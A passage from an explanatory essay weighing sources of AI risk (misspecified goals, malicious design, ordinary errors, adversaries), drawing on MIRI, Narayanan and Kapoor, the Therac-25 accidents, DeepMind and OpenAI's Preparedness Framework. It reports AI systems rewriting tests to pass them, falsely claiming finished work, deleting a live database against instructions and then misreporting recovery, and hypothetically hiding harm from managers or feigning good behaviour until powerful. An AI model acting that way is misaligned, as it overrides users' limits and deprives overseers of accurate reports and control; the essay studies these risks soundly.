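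They call the argument credible but not established, which seems fair. A system whose goal ends tonight would gain little from taking over the world, so the argument depends on what goals future systems have.

The length of the argument is another reason for doubt. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets it out in six premises. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). MIRI rejects the idea that the argument fails if any one premise does, because it thinks many different paths lead to the same catastrophe. It compares possible futures with superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. People who accept every step can therefore still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe.

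### A harmless target pursued too hard

Suppose a hospital with 100 beds and a long waiting list gives an AI system the goal of discharging as many patients as possible each month. The managers choose this measure because discharges are easy to count and usually mean that someone has recovered. With every bed full, the number of discharges in a 30-day month is 3,000 divided by the average stay in days. The recovery rates in this table are invented.

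| Average stay | Discharges per month | Share recovered at discharge | Recovered patients | Patients sent home ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 |
| 5 days | 600 | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| 4 days | 750 | 90% | 675 | 75 |
| 3 days | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| 2 days | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 900 |
| 1 day | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 2,700 |

A weak system can do little more than book scans and transport earlier. It cuts the average stay from six days to five, and 95 more patients recover each month. A manager who saw only this result would reasonably conclude that the target was good.

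A stronger system finds ways to change the discharge rules and brings the average stay down to one day. Its score is now six times the hospital's original score, but it sends 2,700 ill people home every month. The goal hasn't changed, and the harm comes entirely from the system's greater ability to pursue it.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* uses the law to explain how a slightly wrong motivation can lead to wildly different results. In Russell's terms, the score depends on the number of discharges but not on the patients' health, so the system pushes health to an extreme.

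A still more capable system would have options that aren't in the table, such as admitting healthy people and discharging them an hour later. It might also foresee that the managers would change the target if they found out about the ill patients. If the new target were recovered patients, a three-day stay would meet it best, and discharges would fall from 3,000 a month to 1,000. A system that planned far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to hide the ill patients from the managers.

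The managers could avoid most of this harm by requiring every average stay to be at least four days. MIRI would answer that people can't foresee every strategy a superhuman system might find, so any list of such rules will have gaps. This argument is too pessimistic for an ordinary hospital, where doctors would see the same patients return within a week and could tighten the rule. It is more convincing for a system that can stop people from noticing the problem or acting on it.

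### When nobody writes the goal down

The hospital's system has a written target, but the most advanced AI systems today don't. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and this process produces any aims the network has. This raises a serious objection to the older form of the argument. A language model has learned from human writing what people usually mean by their requests, so it seems unlikely to take "discharge as many patients as possible" literally. It may also have no overall goal.

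Yudkowsky and Soares accept this account of how developers make AI. Their second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and their fourth "You Don't Get What You Train For". They and MIRI restate the argument by dividing the problem in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing the right goal for training to reward, and *inner alignment* means getting a chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. It says developers aren't on course for a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because they are nowhere near being able to make a wish that a superintelligence would carry out.

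The restated argument is very different, because even if the makers described human welfare perfectly, training could still produce a system that pursues something else. That is misalignment, only part of which is goal misspecification in the strict sense. Anyone who ranks misspecified goals first because of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is therefore ranking the broader category of misalignment first.

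The main support for the restatement is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it didn't give them a desire to do so. It gave them other drives, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose in the conditions of the time. People later invented junk food and contraception, which let them satisfy their drives without serving the purpose. MIRI expects training to produce similar substitutes for the intended goal, which look right until the system is intelligent enough to find new ways of satisfying them. The hospital could have this problem even with a better target. If it rewarded its AI system whenever a doctor recorded a recovery, the system might come to pursue the entry in the record rather than the recovery itself. Nobody could tell the difference until the system found a way to influence what doctors wrote.

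Yudkowsky and Soares see an early sign of this in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, which has sometimes rewritten the tests meant to check its work. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* they guess that training on code that passed tests produced a preference for passing tests by any means. They also point out that Claude models, when asked, will describe such behaviour as wrong. A model can therefore know what people want without acting on it, which weakens the objection about language models.

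The analogy with evolution has limits. Developers can choose the training data, test the result and train again, and natural selection could do none of these. MIRI itself says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. MIRI also relies heavily on the claim that most possible goals would be bad for people, but that claim matters only if training selects among goals more or less blindly. If training strongly favours some kinds of goal, the question is whether those kinds are dangerous.

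Nobody has settled what goals training will give an AI system. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, considers several possibilities. A system might adopt the goals its developers wrote down, pursue reward for its own sake, or pursue proxies that led to high reward. The forecast gives reasons for and against each. It notes, for instance, that people and organisations don't generally pursue reward for its own sake, and that the closest human comparison might be drug addicts.

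Other researchers doubt that trained systems will have a stable goal. They expect a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a generally intelligent system would need to be able to plan, and that a system that can plan would see that power is useful. Even a system of habits could be dangerous, since training keeps the habits that help get results, and seeking power might be one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* likewise predicts a "scattershot collection of goals" that probably includes self-preservation. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it hardly makes sense to speak of the preferences of models from 2025. Their argument concerns later, more capable systems, so evidence from present ones can support or weaken it only indirectly.

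### The aiming argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that without a solution to alignment, nobody can aim a superintelligence at anything. A villain who built one would lose control of it just as a philanthropist would, so the builder's intentions hardly matter. This is a reason to rank misspecified goals above systems built to harm. Showing that a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic would not be enough, because one built to be hostile could still rank higher.

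Alexander made an early version of this argument when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced the founding of OpenAI in 2015. An interviewer had asked them whether sharing AI widely would help a "Dr. Evil". Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligence, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because people had no right to expect that anybody would be able to control one well enough to use it. Alexander worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral will usually finish first because testing takes time.

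Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument against the idea that responsible countries or companies should race to build superintelligence first. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they write, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." In *Aligned to whom?* they call superintelligence a suicide button, not a genie in a lamp. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reaches a similar conclusion in a paper described in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). He argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will absorb power from the people who build it rather than give them more, as an ordinary tool would.

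This answers Yampolskiy's claim that a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. The designer could add those faults, but they would make little difference if a superintelligence would kill everyone even without being designed to.

How reliable would aiming have to be before malice became the greater danger? Let *a* be the chance that the builder of a superintelligence can aim it, and *m* the chance that a builder who can aim it has malicious purposes. Suppose for now that every unaimed superintelligence and every maliciously aimed one causes an equally bad disaster. Misalignment is then the greater danger if:

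1 − a > a × m, which is the same as a < 1 ÷ (1 + m)

If one builder in ten is malicious, misalignment ranks first unless aiming works more than about 91% of the time. If half are malicious, the threshold falls to 67%. The argument can therefore hold even if aiming is possible, though Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is impossible with present methods. But it depends on unaimed systems being very dangerous. If only one in ten of them caused a disaster, and one builder in ten was malicious, malice would rank first once aiming worked more than half the time.

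### Where the builder's intentions still matter

The aiming argument is weaker for some malicious goals. It applies fully to a dictator who wants to rule forever, because he needs a superintelligence that obeys complicated orders for a very long time. A doomsday cult that wants everyone dead has an easier task, since destruction is much easier to specify than human welfare. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, the cult could succeed by building one without specifying its goals at all.

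Intentions would then affect who chooses to build. Warnings and evidence of danger might persuade a careful company to stop, but they would encourage the cult. The worldwide ban on superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want would therefore face the same difficulty as Yampolskiy's. Malice is thus a reason to enforce the ban strictly, although the disaster would still come from an AI that nobody controlled.

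The aiming argument also applies only to superintelligence. People can already direct weaker systems, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that one motivated person with AI could do what once took a team of experts, such as designing a biological weapon. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that even with superintelligence, the basic danger is the power it confers and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies. On this view, a system that did exactly what its users asked could still lead to disaster. Nielsen adds that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk.

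Current models follow most instructions most of the time, which is also a problem for the claim that nobody can aim AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that a model with strange drives could behave as helpfully as one without them in ordinary conditions, so only unusual conditions can reveal the difference. They cite cases in which models cheated or, in artificial tests, tried to blackmail people. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes less dramatic faults in everyday work, such as models claiming to have finished a task when they clearly haven't.

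These faults show that control over AI systems is imperfect, but criminals can still make good use of imperfectly controlled systems. Good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't establish whether control will last as systems become more capable. MIRI compares relying on such evidence to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

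If control does last, malice becomes more important. Alexander accepted this in 2015, writing that if an AI could quickly become more powerful than the US military and still behave well, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil after all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a dilemma here, because a misaligned AI might take power for itself, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system has to be at least partly aligned before anyone can use it for their own plans. They think that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this, but that good governance would also be essential.

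## The case for ranking ordinary errors first

The arguments for putting malice or misspecified goals first are mostly about very capable AI, but other researchers worry more about AI that does its job badly. People already rely on systems that don't work as their sellers claim, and these systems do harm that investigators can document and engineers can often prevent.

### Whether the system works at all

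The simplest version of this view is the functionality argument. Its supporters complain that scholars, journalists and policymakers debate whether an AI system has good values before anyone has checked that it works. A hospital could spend months asking whether its insulin software treats all patients fairly and never check whether it chooses better doses than a nurse would. If it doesn't, the hospital shouldn't use it, even if it is fair.

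Supporters sort the failures into four classes. The examples in this table are invented.

| Class of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | A company sells software that it says can tell from a patient's face whether the patient is honest. Faces don't contain that information. |
| Engineering failure | A program calculates doses in the wrong units, or has no upper limit on a dose. |
| Failure after deployment | Software that worked in trials on adults gives bad doses when the hospital starts to use it on children. |
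| Failure of communication | A seller advertises 99% accuracy without mentioning that the test left out the hardest cases. |

Only some of these are coding errors. The face-reading program might run exactly as its author intended and still be useless. The class of failures after deployment also includes attacks on a working system, which count as malice rather than error.

Ranking ordinary errors first has a practical advantage. A regulator doesn't need a theory of machine values to act against a product that doesn't do what its advertising promises, because laws on consumer protection and faulty products already cover many such failures.

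### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology. They think most safeguards belong at the point where people put a system to use, because most harm happens there.

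Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that have to bear the cost of accidents to prevent most of them. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has done well, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This incentive is weaker when nobody can tell which product caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media, where researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected people.

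Many of their remedies come from older branches of engineering. A *fail-safe* puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a *circuit breaker* stops a system when a reading passes a limit. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each program gets access only to what its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

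They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, where a speculative risk is one that might turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could do the same for the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade.

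The distinction is useful for deciding what to do next, since a risk that research could rule out is a good subject for research. But it doesn't reduce the expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk of a disaster is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The overall probability is 2%, and until someone does the research, it counts as much as any other 2% risk of the same disaster.

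Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero because organisations test a system on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. MIRI would answer that a clever enough system would behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it. That is plausible for systems not much cleverer than their inspectors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect only such systems.

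"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is normal technology, the most important risks are systemic ones such as entrenched discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance, rather than accidents. The essay helps the case for ranking errors first mainly by ranking misalignment lower and by showing that accidents have remedies.

Their position has changed little since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. People who put misspecified goals first expect such a discontinuity, so the two sides disagree partly about which future to plan for.

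### The Therac-25

The engineer Nancy Leveson has spent decades studying how accidents happen in systems that depend on software. In her approach, system safety, a safe system enforces certain constraints, such as "the pump must never deliver more than this dose in an hour". Programmers, machines, operators, managers and regulators can all help enforce these constraints, and an accident happens when together they fail to. A faulty line of code may contribute to an accident, but an investigator who stops there will miss why one faulty line could hurt anybody.

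Leveson's best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. She notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever fully investigated the accidents, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which was compiled from public documents.

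The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. It was vital that the strong beam never fire without the target in its path.

In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons, then quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made the software miss changes to the beam settings during that time. The screen showed the correct treatment and the turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays.

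The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. Operators often saw messages like this and could carry on by pressing one key. The operator pressed it, and the beam hit the patient again. The intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so nobody outside the room could see or hear that he was in pain. He should have received 180 rads of radiation, but Leveson and Turner report estimates of 16,500 to 25,000.

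AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault and told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital started using it again, and three weeks after the first accident another patient received a fatal overdose in the same way. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out for themselves that the fault depended on how fast the operator typed.

Correcting that error didn't make the machine safe. In January 1987, another error led to a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. The software added one to a counter each time it ran its set-up routine, and it skipped a check on the turntable's position whenever the counter was at zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

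The best evidence for Leveson's approach comes from an older model, the Therac-20. It had the same error as the machine in Tyler, but separate circuits cut off the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position, so the error blew fuses and hurt nobody. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25, which, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains, relied on the computer alone for safety. An independent cut-off would have guarded against both programming errors, including the one that nobody had found yet.

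Engineers haven't fully learned this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson noted that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup may share the faults it is meant to catch.

The Therac-25 case fits this ranking less neatly than its fame suggests. Leveson and Turner called it fairly unusual because it involved coding errors at all. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, as when the people specifying the software leave something out or fail to foresee a situation. Some of these failures to say what the system should do count as misspecified goals. Much of the best evidence about ordinary accidents is therefore not about coding errors in the narrow sense, and an analyst who treats it all as evidence about coding errors will rank them too high.

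### An AI agent that deleted a database

The same approach works for AI agents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it.

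It's hard to say which type of failure this was. It was a semantic error if the agent lost track of the instruction, but closer to misalignment if the agent understood the instruction and ignored it. The agent's explanation that it had panicked doesn't settle the question, because language models can produce a plausible account of their behaviour even when it is false.

For system safety, the answer matters less than the agent's ability to delete the database. Only an instruction in ordinary language protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced changes that included an automatic separation between development and live databases. This separation applies the principle of least privilege, and it would help whether an agent was confused, misaligned or taken over by a hacker.

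The false report about recovery is more worrying than the deletion. Lemkin got the data back because he tried to restore it despite what the agent had told him. A person who relies on the same system to do the work and to explain what went wrong has no independent check, much like the staff in Tyler when the screen showed the right treatment.

Agents like this can be accurate on average without being reliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. For example, two hypothetical agents could each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, so its users can learn to do those themselves. The other fails at random, so no one can tell in advance when it will fail. If it does the same job on five days, it has only a 59%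 chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding on all five.

### What this ranking counts

People who rank errors first care most about harm that has already happened, but they also consider the quality of the evidence and whether a remedy exists. The Therac-25 case is strong on all three because it had known victims, other people could reproduce the fault, and an older machine already had the fix.

Past harm helps show how likely a risk is, and existing remedies help show how tractable it is. The amount of evidence is harder to use in ranking risks, because a poorly understood danger can be as large as a well understood one. AECL's own safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no apparent justification. Such unsupported estimates can be far too low as well as far too high. Evidence is more valuable for showing whether a remedy worked. A hospital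 that installs a cut-off circuit can count overdoses before and after, but nobody can yet run a comparable test on a method of aligning superintelligence.

This view tends to leave out neglectedness. Many people may already be working to prevent harm that is frequent, documented and preventable. Companies already pay for testing, and Google DeepMind's researchers set mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering can deal with them. The functionality argument is strongest where few people are doing that work, as when a public agency buys a system based on a sales presentation and uses it on people who can't refuse.

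### Doubts about extinction

Ordinary errors also rank higher if the other risks are unlikely. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and said that it "depends on dubious assumptions" about how life, intelligence, technology and society develop. They accepted that AI might accidentally kill many people, perhaps millions, but thought that a flawed and not very intelligent system was more likely to do so. Their example was the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which simply follows instructions on a tape.

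They considered how one species has wiped out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines could run everything from mines to chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. They also compared the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however small its probability.

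The point about dependence is good, but the dependence could end, since AI companies are trying to automate as much work as they can. The chances to intervene are only useful if people recognise them and are willing to give up the profits. The comparison with Pascal is weaker, because it works against someone who multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, and most people who put misspecified goals first think the probability is large. They may be wrong, but calling their argument a wager doesn't show that the probability is small.

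Richards and colleagues wanted attention to go to flawed systems, and also to surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. Most of those other harms come from AI that works as intended, so their essay is better evidence against ranking rogue AI first than for ranking ordinary errors first.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also put urgent harms ahead of extinction, partly because AI progress seemed to be slowing and agents seemed far from able to do AI research. That part of the argument is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues, who share many of the paper's priorities, now expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to test regularly whether it can automate AI research. Anyone who still wants to deal with present harms first needs a reason that doesn't depend on slow progress.

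### Small losses and large ones

We may learn very little about rare disasters from a long record of small accidents. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first overdose there, and each safe treatment made the staff trust it more. A kind of disaster with a 26% chance of happening every year still has about a 5% chance of not happening in ten years. A decade without a disaster is therefore weak evidence against a risk of even 10% a year, and for a new technology the future may not resemble the past at all.

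*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI develops abilities that surprise even its developers, which makes its risks hard to judge from past patterns. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They agreed that the transition would not be smooth by default, but argued that investing in resilience would help with many different dangers, including unforeseen ones. This is a reasonable policy for harm that people can recover from, but it can't help after a disaster that nobody survives.

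Supporters of ranking errors first can also reply that errors don't always stay small. On 13 November 2026 a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. It led to 16,000 cancelled flights, according to AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre optic line.

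L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, described it differently. According to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), two types of router were incompatible, a recent change from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse, and the system was soon flooded with more messages than it could handle. Instability spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. Leveson's approach would focus on why trouble in one place could spread to so many others, rather than on which part was to blame.

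Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. The clearest connection with AI is indirect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that AI had helped find flaws, and that some NSA systems failed to restart after staff installed the security patches that followed.

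These outages are therefore evidence about complicated networks and apply to AI only by analogy. They show that a routine fault can stop a large part of a country's air travel without anyone intending it. They also show the limits of such a fault, since flights resumed the same evening.

AI could make cascades worse if many organisations came to depend on the same system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different insulin software, and each program has a 1% chance per year of a fault that injures ten patients. On average there will be ten faults and 100 injuries a year, and the problem will be well known. If all the hospitals instead use one program with the same 1% chance of a fault, the average is still 100 injuries a year, but a single fault injures 10,000 patients, and there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one.

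Narayanan and Kapoor write that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, though they consider the concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. They recommend relying less on any one company or system. The more the case for ranking errors first depends on disasters of this kind, the less it can rest on harm that people have already seen.

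## The case for ranking adversaries above mistakes

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, give ordinary errors little space in their plans for preventing the worst harms. They concentrate on people who use AI to do damage and on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Both are adversaries that, unlike a faulty line of code, can look for a way around the safeguards.

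Suppose a bug makes a hospital's insulin software order a lethal dose once in 10,000 days, and a separate cut-off circuit fails to stop one such dose in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a patient will receive a lethal dose about once in 10 million days, or 27,000 years. But someone who wants to kill a patient can disconnect the circuit before changing the dose. The 27,000-year estimate doesn't apply to such an attack, because the same person causes both failures.

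Adversaries also make testing less useful. If one input in a million triggers a fault, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding it. A hospital that enters 1,000 doses a year could accept that risk, because it would trigger the fault about once in 1,000 years. But an attacker who discovers the input can trigger the fault deliberately at any time.

### Why Google DeepMind sets mistakes aside

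Shah and colleagues name a driver for each of DeepMind's four risk areas: an adversarial user for misuse, an adversarial AI for misalignment, the complexity of the real world for mistakes, and things like incentives and culture for structural risks. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't easily create.

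Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think mistakes are significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Where there is no adversary, they expect testing and other standard engineering practices to reduce the risk drastically, and to work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on a person's. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Where people have to defend against attackers, Shah and colleagues expect the same defences to stop accidents.

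One reason to rank adversaries above mistakes is that adversaries adapt to repairs. When the AI in the power-grid example overloads a transmission line, engineers can give it the maintenance records it lacked or install a device that disconnects overloaded lines, and they can expect the repair to last. A hacker with the same access would look for another weak point.

This ranking covers only severe harm, meaning an incident that could "significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues set no exact threshold, but they exclude harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes. That rules out most of the accidents that concern people who rank errors first, so the two sides disagree partly about which harms to count. Shah and colleagues admit that safety engineering has such a good record against severe harm partly because so few incidents count as severe.

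The ranking also depends on how misalignment and mistakes are defined. Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, and as a mistake if the cause lies outside them. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. Software that rejects loan applicants for belonging to a minority is misaligned because the bias is inside the model.

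A coding error can cause misalignment, as when a reversed sign in the training formula teaches a model to do harm. Shah and colleagues also list a flawed objective, which leads to what they call specification gaming, as one of two sources of misalignment. Their scheme therefore gives misspecified goals a high priority and splits coding errors between an area they work on and one they set aside.

### What DeepMind still recommends against mistakes

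Shah and colleagues recommend four measures against mistakes:

- **Make AI systems more capable.** Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- **Keep AI out of extreme situations.** There are few settings in which a handful of wrong actions could cause severe harm, so governments could ban AI from them. The leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
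- **Use a shield.** A separate system checks that each action is safe before the AI can carry it out. Engineers used this method with an AI system that cooled a data centre.
- **Deploy in stages.** Developers start where little is at stake and move to riskier settings as they find and fix faults, as makers of self-driving cars do.

More capability can make the other dangers worse, since a system that understands a power grid better would also be more useful to someone planning to attack it. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their systems, and Shah and colleagues cite the amount of existing work on capabilities as one reason not to focus safety research on mistakes.

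They name two settings where a mistake could still cause severe harm. The first is scientific research, where an AI system might invent something destructive without recognising the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones, which an AI might have developed if scientists had not already warned of the risks. The second is war, where competition could push armed forces to use AI even though they know it might fail.

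### Whether safety engineering can keep up

Engineers learned much of their safety practice from accidents like those with the Therac-25. This is a problem for DeepMind's argument because Shah and colleagues themselves say that developers can't wait to observe severe harms before preventing them. For most risks, they favour releasing a technology gradually, watching what goes wrong and then tightening the rules, but they want precautions in advance for severe harms. They cite the Manhattan Project scientists, who worked out on paper whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

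If safety engineering depends on past accidents, it may not prevent a new kind of accident that is disastrous the first time. But engineers already know that an independent cut-off is safer than relying on one program, and they can apply that lesson to a machine that has never failed. They are more likely to miss hazards that nobody has thought of.

Staged deployment can reveal some of those hazards, but only if the stages last long enough. Suppose a fault in the insulin software appears about once in 10,000 days of use at a hospital. A trial in ten hospitals for 100 days has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a three-year trial in the same hospitals has about a 67% chance. If the seller expands to 5,000 hospitals after the shorter trial, the fault will appear about every two days.

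Shah and colleagues think that AI could speed up AI research so much that people would have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They still expect to be able to test their methods as they go, because they think abilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, even if progress is fast in calendar time. Such testing works for faults that show up in a laboratory. It helps less with the insulin software, because faster research doesn't shorten a hundred days of use in a hospital. Simulations are faster, but their designers may leave out the same facts that the AI lacks, such as a late lunch or a line that needs maintenance.

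Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also treat deliberate harm and accidents differently. They say laws, police forces and social norms have been fairly effective at preventing severe deliberate harm, but they expect AI to disrupt these institutions. AI could give more people the means to do great damage, help them avoid detection, and let one person act without human helpers. It could also change faster than defences do. Some of this applies to accidents too, since one operator can put thousands of AI agents to work and safety regulators may adapt no faster than the police.

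The best reason to think AI would weaken the institutions that prevent crime more than those that prevent accidents is that criminals look for gaps in the defences, while accidents happen at those gaps only by chance. That supports ranking misuse higher, but it doesn't show that old safety practices will work as well as before.

The claim that defences against attackers also stop accidents is only partly right. A limit on how much insulin a pump can deliver protects against both a murderer and a bug. Passwords and background checks don't stop the bug, because the faulty software already has permission to set the dose. DeepMind's argument is strongest where AI joins an industry that already has cut-offs, inspectors and a long record of accidents, and weakest where AI does work nobody has done before.

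### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI decides what to prioritise by examining what its models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the conditions for making a capability a Tracked Category, which the company measures closely and prepares safeguards for. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets all five conditions:

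- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** There is a plausible account of who or what would cause harm above the threshold, and how.
- **Net new:** Without advanced AI, the same people could not do this harm on the same scale or at the same cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
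- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after the event that sets it off.

These conditions apply to capabilities, so applying them to causes of danger takes some interpretation. The answers in the following table are the author's reading, not OpenAI's.

| Condition | Hostile by design | Coding error | Misspecified goal |
|---|---|---|---|
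| Plausible | Yes. An army could build such a system, or a saboteur could alter one. | Yes, if AI runs something as large as a power grid. | Yes, although researchers dispute several steps on the way to catastrophe. |
| Measurable | Partly. Testers can measure what a system could do, but may miss a hidden loyalty. | Partly. Tests find many faults, but no single capability tracks the danger. | Poorly. A system may behave well only while people are testing it. |
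| Severe | Yes | Rarely. Few single faults could kill thousands of people. | Yes, for very capable systems |
| Net new | Yes, if AI replaces people who could have refused to help. | Mostly no. Software faults are much older than advanced AI. | Yes, if the system can outwit the people in charge of it. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often | Sometimes. An overdose is immediate, but people can usually stop the machine before thousands die. | Yes, if the system can resist correction. |

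On this reading, coding errors are weakest on severity and novelty, and misspecified goals are weakest on measurability. Systems built to harm come closest to meeting every condition.

A danger must meet every condition to become a Tracked Category, whereas in a calculation of expected harm, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Suppose OpenAI can measure a danger that has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people but can't measure another that has a 3% chance of doing so. Only the first could become a Tracked Category, even though its expected harm is 1,000 deaths and the second's is 3,000.

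OpenAI requires measurement because its rules depend on thresholds, and it can't follow them without a way to tell when a model has reached one. A model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified them.

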